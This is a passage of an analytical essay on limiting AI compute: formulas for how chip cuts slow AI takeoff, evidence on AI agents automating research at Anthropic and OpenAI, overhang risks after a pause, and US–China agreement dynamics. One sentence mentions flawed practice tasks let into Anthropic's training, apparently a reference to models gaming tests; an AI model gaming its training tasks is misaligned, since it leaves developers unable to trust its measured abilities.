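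The baseline is a company whose compute and staff stop growing at the same time. If takeoff took two years with a fixed stock of chips, it would take about 12 years with a tenth as many.

A formula for the slowdown uses three quantities. The first is k, the factor by which compute falls. The second is a, the elasticity of research effort to compute, so a k-fold cut in compute reduces research effort by a factor of k<sup>a</sup>. The third is b, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so once methods are m times better, the same effort improves them m<sup>b</sup> times more slowly.

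Of the two companies, the one with fewer chips reaches a given capability later and with less computation, so its methods must by then be better than the other company's were when it reached the same capability. Here m is how many times better they are, and N is the slowdown.

Each company becomes more capable by adding effective compute, which it produces by running its chips with its current methods. The smaller company has k times fewer chips but gets m times more out of each, so

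N = k / m

When the stock of chips is fixed, effective compute eventually grows at the same rate as the efficiency of methods. N must therefore also be the factor by which the smaller company's methods improve more slowly. It makes less research effort, and it is working on methods that are already better and so harder to improve:

N = k<sup>a</sup> × m<sup>b</sup>

The first equation gives m = k/N. Putting this into the second gives N = k<sup>a</sup> × (k/N)<sup>b</sup>, and collecting the N terms gives N<sup>1+b</sup> = k<sup>a+b</sup>. Therefore

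N = k<sup>(a+b)/(1+b)</sup>

For a tenfold cut in compute, k is 10. When forecasters asked AI researchers how such a cut would affect their work, typical answers implied that it would go about 2.5 times more slowly. That makes a about 0.4, because 10<sup>0.4</sup> is about 2.5. With b = 1.7, the exponent is 2.1/2.7, or about 0.78, and the slowdown is 10<sup>0.78</sup>, or about 6. The value of b was chosen here to match the median estimate, not measured.

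Progress is slowest just after the cut, when it slows by the full factor of ten. It then speeds up as the company's methods improve relative to its smaller stock of chips, until the slowdown settles at a factor of about six. By then, the company's methods are about 1.7 times better than the larger company's at the same capability.

The result changes a good deal with a and b:

| Slowdown from a tenfold cut | b = 0.3 | b = 1.7 | b = 5 |
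|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1 (research hardly needs chips) | 2.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| a = 0.4 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| a = 0.7 (research needs many chips) | 5.9 | 7.7 | 8.9 |

Even when research hardly needs experiments, a tenfold cut in compute at least halves the pace of progress in these examples, because the company also has fewer chips for training. The formula may understate the effect somewhat. It treats AI development as one continuous training run, but new methods sometimes force a company to train a model from scratch, which takes much longer with few chips.

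The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of Kokotajlo's proposed 20% cap on the research share of compute, which would have cut OpenAI's research compute 2.5-fold in 2025. With the same a and b, takeoff would be about half as fast, assuming total compute stays fixed. If OpenAI's total compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, its research compute would return to its previous level in just under a year. A cap on the research share would therefore gain much more time if the growth of total compute were also limited.

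The timing of a cut also matters. In a separate calculation with the same assumptions about software, the leading company lost 90% of its present and future compute, and the chip supply chain was also damaged. An early cut delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, while a cut close to the end of the final training delayed it by about six months.

### Whether AI researchers could do without more chips

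All of these estimates give experiment compute a large role. The opposing view is that AI agents will soon supply so much research labor that a fixed stock of chips won't limit progress. Better methods would produce better AI agents, which would find still better methods, and progress could speed up with no new hardware. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues assume there won't be one, and they say their forecast is valid only until one begins.

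In one version of the model, labor also drives research. The result doesn't change if labor growth slows along with compute growth. That slowdown is plausible for human staff, since a company that can't expand its data centers may also hire fewer people. AI agents are different because they need less compute as methods improve, so a company could run more of them every year on the same chips.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the main objection to such an explosion. AI researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, so beyond some point extra researchers would only wait longer for chips. Economists have a standard formula for production with two inputs that need each other:

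speed of progress = [0.5 × K<sup>ρ</sup> + 0.5 × L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here K is compute and L is research labor, both equal to 1 today, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the labor term shrinks toward zero as L grows, and the speed approaches a ceiling of 0.5<sup>1/ρ</sup> × K, which more or better researchers cannot raise.

| ρ | Highest possible speed with today's compute |
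|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No ceiling |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. The figure for American manufacturing is about −0.4, which would limit AI research to six times its present speed. This ceiling is proportional to K, so removing 90% of the chips would lower it tenfold. If research has a hard bottleneck of this kind, a limit on compute would be most effective when AI researchers became plentiful, because only the supply of chips would then be holding back progress.

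Forethought doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. Manufacturing studies typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of workers to machines, but automated research could increase labor many thousandfold. The studies also cover extra workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Over longer periods, companies also reorganize their work to use whatever is abundant, and fast AI agents might do this in weeks.

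Another weakness of the formula is that it takes today's mix of chips and people as its starting point. If the world had the same chips but only one slow AI researcher, the formula with ρ at −0.4 would imply that adding a billion brilliant colleagues could speed up progress only sixfold. That is absurd, because most of the chips would have been sitting idle before the colleagues arrived. Compute has grown much faster than research staff, so today's companies may also be shorter of labor than the formula assumes.

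Researchers need chips to run experiments, and better methods let them run more experiments on the same chips. A skeptic can reply that the important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that a company can run only a few of these. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's compute for a decade, so the number of such experiments has fallen, yet methods have kept improving.

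The reply is somewhat persuasive, but if many methods help most at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues think, then much of that improvement came from growing training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this as a key question in the debate. If the important improvements help only with a lot of compute, fast progress from software alone is much less likely.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that fully automating AI research would at first make software progress about eight times faster than in 2020–24, with a range from 2 to 32. It gives about a 60% chance that progress would then keep accelerating for a while. Forethought puts the chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware at 10 to 40%. It thinks compute would hold research back late in such an explosion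 but not at the start, because ρ, which measures how easily research labour can substitute for compute, is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance of an explosion as extreme as 100,000-fold growth in a year. A limit on chips would therefore probably leave a government some time to react, but that chance is far too high to ignore. An eightfold increase in research speed would cancel much of the delay from halting compute growth, even if progress never accelerated further.

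The AI Futures group, whose model includes a compute bottleneck, has a similar doubt. In its simulations, takeoff sometimes takes only months and sometimes stalls until more chips arrive. The model gives a 43% chance that takeoff lasts less than three years. Lifland raises this to 60%, partly because companies with huge amounts of AI labor could choose research that needs fewer experiments.

### What automated research has shown so far

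These arguments were largely theoretical in 2025, but by autumn 2026 AI agents were doing a substantial part of the research at the leading companies. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. "Leads" means that the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

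OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in August the company's research agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents finished research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers handed over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes.

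The agents are much better at some parts of research than others. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a training run, 35% when launching one, and 25% when writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they still have poor research judgment and plan experiments badly.

People also still came up with most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited every core idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

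The best direct evidence of how much faster AI is improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the nonprofit access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own index of test results gave a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though METR called that share very uncertain.

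METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against a strict reading of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress speeds up only when compute growth does, and suggests that labor from AI agents also matters.

Training compute can't explain a change in the pace of progress if it grew no faster than before, but it may still have supplied much of the progress in both periods. Suppose that half of the earlier progress came from growing training compute and half from better methods. If the total pace then doubled while compute grew as before, compute would now supply a quarter of the progress and methods three quarters. Stopping the growth of training compute would at first slow progress by a quarter, compared with half before the pace doubled. Any further slowdown would depend on how much the search for better methods needs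 chips.

The agents also run on chips, so when chips are scarce, a company has to choose between running more agents and running more experiments. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents that would have cost an outside customer $2,400 a day, and the heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000 worth. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, only compute limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

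OpenAI's September report suggests that experiments may become a tighter constraint as agents take over the coding. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, although the company also had far more compute than a year earlier. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other obstacles disappear. For example, if coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it instantaneous, research can go at most twice as fast. The remaining time goes to choosing experiments and waiting for results.

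METR, however, saw no sign that a lack of experiment compute, training compute, data or ideas would seriously slow Anthropic over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic has huge contracts for additional chips, so the finding probably describes a company whose compute keeps growing and may not hold for one with a fixed stock.

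Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are hard to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

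OpenAI got more revealing answers when it asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If the elasticity a is 0.4, losing 30% of compute would reduce research effort by only about 13%, and researchers who thought the agents doubled their output should have been willing to give up more than 80%. The agents may help much less than the 12-fold figure suggests, researchers may think compute matters more than an elasticity of 0.4 implies, or they may be reluctant to give up compute for which they have already planned experiments.

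A rule against one kind of experiment can leave total research nearly unchanged, because researchers can use the compute for other experiments. On August 7, OpenAI restricted experiments with models of the GPT-6 Astra class after signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the restricted models' share of chips for one type of training fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Researchers could not offset a limit on total compute this way.

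### Evidence that could narrow the range

Much of the disagreement concerns a, the elasticity of research effort to compute, and most estimates come from asking researchers to imagine having fewer chips. A company could measure it by giving comparable teams different amounts of compute for several months, letting them all use as many agents as their budgets allowed, and comparing the improvements they found. If a team with a tenth of the compute progressed 2.5 times more slowly, the current estimate would be about right. If agents allowed that team to keep pace, limits on compute would delay progress much less than the models predict.

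A second test would take the best methods such teams found on small models and try them at full scale. If the methods worked equally well, that would support Forethought's view that small experiments are enough for research. If many failed, or if the methods most valuable at full scale showed no benefit in small tests, research would need large amounts of compute even with unlimited AI labor. The test would be expensive, but companies already run parts of it whenever they decide what to include in a new model.

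If a construction delay or a moratorium stopped a company's stock of chips from growing while its agents kept improving, its rate of progress would also show outsiders directly how far better agents can substitute for more chips. Outsiders would need regular figures on how much compute the company uses for training, experiments and agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research is done by AI.

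METR has already seen some of the relevant evidence in Anthropic's records of how efficient its methods had become and how it used its training compute. For the public version of the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then see at least one company's data on bottlenecks before judging how much delay a limit on chips would gain.

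## Whether a pause would store up a sudden jump

A pause could lose part of the time it gains if AI development speeds up afterward. This could happen if there is an overhang, a supply of unused chips or methods that would allow a sudden jump in capability once the pause ends. Critics of a pause fear that developers would use up this supply within months, leaving safety researchers less time to study nearly dangerous models than if nobody had paused.

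A hardware overhang builds up when developers stop training larger models but chipmakers keep delivering chips. A limit on chip production prevents this, but it may do little about a software overhang, which builds up when researchers keep finding better methods while the number of chips stays fixed.

### How a pause on training stores up compute

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of agreements to restrain AI, assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. If only training stops, the compute available at the restart is

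compute at restart = compute at start × 2<sup>months paused ÷ 6</sup>

A two-year pause covers four six-month doublings, so developers would restart with 16 times as much compute. They would have twice as much after a six-month pause, the minimum that the 2023 open letter asked for, and about 17% more after a six-week delay.

At least one company's compute has grown this fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, slightly more than a 16-fold increase. The world's total grows more slowly, at 2.6-fold a year, so it would be about seven times as large at the end of a two-year pause as at the start.

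If chip production also stopped, developers would have slightly fewer chips after two years than at the start, because some would wear out. Methods might still improve. The table assumes they normally become three times as efficient each year. The third row assumes a fixed stock of chips slows research, so that efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year.

| What stops for two years | Chips | Efficiency of methods | Effective compute at the restart |
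|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 16× | 9× | 144× |
| Large training runs and chip production | 1× | 9× | 9× |
| The same, if scarce chips slow research | 1× | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| Training, chip production and research on methods | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Even a 144-fold jump would only return AI to where it would have been without a pause, because the same chips and methods would have arrived anyway. Critics object to the speed of that return. A pause on training alone has another drawback, even if the return is slow. If it delays the first dangerous model by two years, 16 times as many chips will be ready to run copies of that model when it appears.

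The usual objection to a pause, that it would store up a sudden jump, is also an argument for limiting chips, because chipmakers could not quickly make up for a freeze on production. At their 2025 rate of output, the stock of chips would grow by only about two thirds in the first year after the freeze. Faster growth would require more factory capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that a major factory upgrade takes about two years. The first new chips could be much better than the old ones if design work had continued during the freeze, which is one reason to restrict design work too, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

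Plans for restraint differ widely in how much they risk a sudden jump. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced do not limit their chip purchases. Plan A deliberately lets compute grow, which is why it needs a way to destroy the new data centers if the deal fails. The hardwired pause avoids most of the problem, because inference-only chips could pile up for a decade without adding to the compute available for training.

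### OpenAI's case for starting early

In February 2023 OpenAI used the idea of an overhang to argue for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. It defined AGI as AI that is generally smarter than people. According to a passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, many at the company thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff, partly because an early start would probably mean "less of a compute overhang".

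The argument depends on how many chips exist when AGI arrives. If chips are scarce and expensive, developers can't immediately make the first AGI much larger or run huge numbers of copies. If AGI comes ten years later, chips will be plentiful and cheap, and takeoff could be much faster. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can study the systems that matter during takeoff. It also warns that a moratorium on large training runs would directly enlarge the overhang, the stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use.

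One reader of OpenAI's plans objected that developers in 2023 were using far less compute than they could have bought, so there would have been a large overhang even if AGI had arrived early. This is still partly true. In 2024, OpenAI spent less than a tenth of its research compute budget on final training runs, so it could have done a much larger run by giving up other work.

The argument also works only if the supply of chips doesn't grow too quickly in the meantime. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* seems to allow for this, since it suggested that the leading developers might at some point have to agree to limit growth in the compute used for new models. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that this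 would increase the overhang Altman had said he wanted to avoid.

Altman did not raise $7 trillion, but OpenAI has expanded enormously since then. Its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* announced that the company had already secured the 10 gigawatts it had planned for 2029, and said the only responsible way to meet demand was to "build more compute, faster". Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* describes a company memo that set a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030. In August, OpenAI leased a single 10-gigawatt campus (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026). Altman eventually wants to add a gigawatt every week (Bass and Ghaffary, *Sachin Katti*).

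OpenAI has been less certain of its pace since the November elections. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that the company has discussed revising the capacity it expects for 2027.

OpenAI could reply that chips in use aren't an overhang, because a company that trains larger models as its chips arrive advances steadily and builds up little unused capacity. That is a fair answer to the fear of a sudden jump, but it doesn't defend OpenAI's 2023 argument that scarce compute would keep takeoff slow. If OpenAI reaches 30 gigawatts, it will have about 16 times as much power as in 2025, and its computing power will have grown even more because chips keep getting more efficient. AI that can automate research would then arrive when compute is far more plentiful. To keep takeoff slow for the reason OpenAI gave, developers would have to start early and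 also limit the growth of chips.

### The argument that a pause would backfire

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose used the idea to argue against pauses. Most proposals at the time restricted training but not the development of chips, which have many other uses and are harder to restrict politically. Belrose assumed that the computing power available for a given price would keep doubling every 2.5 years, making it 16 times as high after a ten-year pause and 256 times as high after a twenty-year pause. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole increase immediately.

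Belrose considered a sudden jump especially dangerous because people make AI safe by trial and error. When each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can find mistakes while they are small and use tested models to help with the next one. A pause would limit researchers to weaker models for years and then give them too little time with stronger ones. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but Belrose doubted that governments would manage it, particularly if countries outside the agreement were catching up.

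Belrose's figure of 16 takes ten years to reach because it counts only the falling price of computation. Spending on chips has risen so fast since Belrose wrote that a pause of about two years could now have the same effect. But several newer plans limit chips as well as training, and the hardware argument is much weaker against them.

One reply from supporters of a pause, *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (August 2023), argues that a pause would also reduce investment in chips, factories and research, and the number of people entering the field. Some steps must happen in sequence, so they might take nearly as long after a pause as without one. The essay adds that a pause would reduce safety researchers' time with advanced models only if the catch-up were faster than the takeoff that would have happened anyway. If takeoff would have lasted two years, for example, developers would have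 to use up the overhang in months for researchers to lose time.

This last point matters more now that forecasts of takeoff's length have fallen. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 run with growing compute, takeoff lasted only 1.3 years, which leaves less time for a jump after a pause to cut. But the extra compute could also make takeoff faster, and the essay barely discusses that.

A critic in the discussion of the essay calculated that after a three-year pause, the same money would buy a training run with 4,096 times as much effective compute. The critic assumed a 64-fold gain from three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, and an equal gain from better methods. The figure for chips is far too high if Belrose's rate is right, since computation would then become only 2.3 times cheaper in three years. The critic argues more convincingly that a pause on training would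 not stop the supply of chips from growing, because people would keep buying them to run existing models.

### How abrupt the jump would be

Developers would need time to use the extra chips. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in four to six months. The largest training runs usually grow fivefold a year, so they take about 21 months to become 16 times as large. A developer who already had the chips could prepare for a run of that size, finish it in the usual four to six months, and then test the model. If the whole process took five to ten months, training runs would grow about two to four times as fast as usual, which would be a serious acceleration but not an overnight jump.

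It is unclear whether a model trained this way would be as good as one developed step by step. *Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, considers two extremes. After a pause, developers might catch up completely with where they would have been, or they might only resume their old pace, so that a two-year pause would delay all later progress by two years. AI Impacts expects something in between. A training run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would go better if the developer had learned from one of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year earlier. A pause would also deprive developers of the revenue and research tools that better models bring, though this loss may be smaller now than it seemed in 2023, because existing models already earn a lot of money and do much of the research.

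More chips would also allow more experiments. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that four times as much research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. By this rule, 16 times as much would quadruple the pace, and work that took a year before the pause would take three months afterward.

#### Demand for chips during a pause

A pause on training would probably reduce chip sales by less than its supporters hope. Final training runs use only a small part of AI compute, and companies would still want chips to serve customers. But investors also buy chips because they expect better models, and some of that spending would disappear. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, it would grow 4 times over a two-year pause instead of 16 times.

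A pause's effect on demand for chips may grow. Epoch AI expects that the leading developers could use a much bigger share of the world's compute within a few years, and chipmakers would then depend more on the companies that a pause restricts.

Demand from customers would also slow the restart, because the chips bought during a pause would already be in use. A developer that wanted all of those chips for one enormous training run would have to stop serving its paying customers.

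#### Lifting a pause gradually

A government could end a pause gradually, raising the ceiling on training runs in steps and requiring tests before each one. If the ceiling doubled every three months, a 16-fold increase would take a year, and the government could stop if any step went badly. Carlsmith argues in a later essay for keeping restraint in place at each new level of capability, with standards that developers have to meet before going further. He argues that people are misled when they imagine a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged.

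This answer holds only while governments stay in control, not if an agreement collapses or a company finds a way around it. A hardware overhang is therefore most dangerous when a pause fails, and a limit on chips makes that failure less harmful.

#### Evidence from other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for the same pattern, in which an outside event stops a technology, an important input keeps improving, and progress then catches up quickly. It found no good example.

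The closest example of such a jump was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not really resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, though it didn't quite return to the earlier trend and soon stalled again. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, a LessWrong discussion of the research, considers the US Navy between the world wars as another partial case, but the causes seem to have been different.

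Bans show even less sign of a jump. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper once the ban ended. In 1974 American scientists stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a year later they replaced the ban with strict guidelines. AI Impacts thinks this is typical, since governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules. A ban can also drive away investors and skilled people, who may be slow to return.

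This is reasonable evidence that a jump is not the normal result of a pause, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because few technologies depend on an input that grows several-fold every year. One reader objected that compute may be the main bottleneck in AI and will keep getting cheaper whatever happens to frontier models. The land speed record supports that objection, because jet engines kept improving to meet demand from airlines and air forces. AI chips would likewise keep improving because people want to run existing models.

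#### When a faster return adds to the danger

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a jump need not make a pause harmful. In its model, exposure is the risk of disaster added up over time. Developers run some risk for as long as they hold a dangerous model, and some from each step to a more capable one. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, they later spend less time at each dangerous level.

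In the paper's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 of exposure while developers wait and reduces later exposure by 0.201. Waiting becomes more dangerous as the developers' model becomes more capable. The increase and the reduction are equal if the pause starts in month 12.8, and a pause that starts later raises total exposure.

The result depends on an assumption about how speed affects risk. In the model, moving up twice as fast doubles the monthly risk from new steps but halves the number of months, so the total risk from those steps stays the same. If haste made each step more dangerous, for example because testers had no time to find faults, a fast return could cancel the reduction in risk. The flawed practice tasks that Anthropic let into training are a reason to think haste does have this effect.

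### Methods that pile up while chips are frozen

A freeze on chips would leave researchers free to look for better methods, but experts disagree about whether they would still find them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered if regulators had limited the size of training runs. It concludes that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues think such limits might slow it substantially, because many improvements help most in very large runs.

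Both could be right, because researchers might discover a method in a small experiment but need an enormous training run to get much benefit from it. The effect of a freeze would then depend on how common such methods are.

If a method works equally well at every scale, developers can use it as soon as they find it, so no backlog of unused methods builds up. Their models keep improving on the same chips, and AI becomes more dangerous gradually during the freeze rather than suddenly afterward.

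Methods that need a larger scale would accumulate during a pause, because developers could not get the full value of those methods on existing chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. Even a great leap in methods, such as one AI researchers might produce, would then have a limited effect until developers had built up enough chips. After a freeze on chip production ended, new chips would arrive over years, so the gains from this overhang would also arrive gradually.

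The worst case is a ban on large training runs while chip production and research continue. If the ban ended after two years, developers could apply two years of new methods to 16 times as many chips in their first large run. A limit on training is therefore safer if it gets stricter as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, MIRI's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 10<sup>23</sup> after two years to keep capability at the same level.

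Carlsmith uses a similar calculation to estimate how soon a project outside the rules could catch up. He cites research that found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. He expects methods to improve more slowly if a pause leaves fewer people and chips for research, but AI agents could speed up that improvement.

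If AI agents doubled the pace at which methods improve, two years of research would make the methods 81 times as efficient instead of nine. That is five times the gain from the 16-fold growth in chips that a freeze would have prevented. Such a pace may be impossible with a fixed stock of chips, since the agents and their experiments would compete for them. If it is possible, a freeze would also need a limit on how much compute goes to research. Carlsmith points out that research on methods is much harder to monitor than chips, though it currently needs large experiments that inspectors could look for.

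## Whether rivals could keep an agreement, and for how long

The main objection to limits on compute is that a country that holds back gives its rivals time to catch up. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies could keep using methods that had already spread from the United States and might take the lead within a year or so. Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States. Both governments may therefore keep racing even if each would prefer that nobody did.

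An agreement to stop together works only if each side can discover cheating in time to respond. The time available depends on how far apart the two countries are in AI capability, how fast a secret project could work and how many chips it could hide.

### The balance between the United States and China

The United States is far ahead in chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the US share of the world's high-performance AI compute at about 75% in 2025, and the European Union's at less than 5%. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and 10% is in China. Fithian, one of the researchers behind the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI. This is plausible. A 10% share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would give China about 2 million,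 more than OpenAI's 1.7 million, but OpenAI has expanded enormously since then.

Chinese companies may use more advanced chips than official sales suggest. Developers fill a model with pseudorandom numbers before training it. The arrangement of these numbers depends partly on the type of chip that generated them, and traces of that arrangement can survive training. In November the researcher Will Depue reported finding traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, although US rules strictly limit exports of these chips to China. According to Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*, Depue's method correctly identified the type of chip used for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The method can't show where the chips were, so the companies could have smuggled them or rented them abroad.

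The US Commerce Department restricted such renting on November 16. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that experts said the rule closed a loophole that had given China access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips. The United States still licenses some chip sales to China, including sales of Nvidia's older H200.

The American lead in models is less clear than the lead in chips. Trump claimed in September that the lead in models was at least a year and perhaps 18 months, while MIRI estimated in 2025 that it was about six months. In mid-2026, AISI tested two leading open models and found them four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

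### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and in Shenzhen on November 19. At the first meeting they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence". They also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

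Before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides wanted to use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. Afterward, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

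None of these steps limits chips, training or research. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and accused China of wanting to stop American progress, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that the technology has some bad elements people have to watch.

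Xi has been more open to cooperation, at least in public. In Shenzhen he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But he proposed no limit either, and China objected to the new rule on remote access to chips. Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents* reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

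The incident channel could still help a later agreement, because a government that finds signs of cheating needs a way to ask about them before it responds. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes an analyst who thinks progress is much easier on farm trade than on AI and chip controls.

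### A leader, a follower and the spread of methods

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* to find out how long an agreement between two such rivals could last. One country leads in AI and the other follows. The follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term represents methods that spread from the leader to the follower. In the main example, δ is 10.6% a month, so a follower that did no research of its own would still close about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. Progress from copying slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy.

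The follower starts six months behind, and copying supplies 81% of its initial progress. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, which is twice the original lead. A simpler version of the model, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows why:

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the gap when the leader stops and a is the speed of the follower's own research. If the leader is six months ahead and the follower takes 12 months to catch up, copying must supply about 80% of the follower's initial progress. The follower then closes nearly 70% of the gap in the first six months, mostly by copying. Closing the rest takes another six months because the follower increasingly has to do the research itself.

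The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead. In Gan's simulation, a one-year pause spent on safety research lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for a year, the chance is only slightly lower, at 27%. The advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, and a two-year joint pause lowers the chance to 7%.

These low figures depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country has safely developed AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the other country's program stays dangerous until it reaches the same point, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even after a two-year joint pause.

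### Why an honest pause leaves less time to respond

If both countries honor a pause, their models stop improving, so the gap between them stays the same. But companies keep buying chips to serve their customers. Under Gan's assumptions, compute doubles every six months, and the speed at which either country could do research doubles every year.

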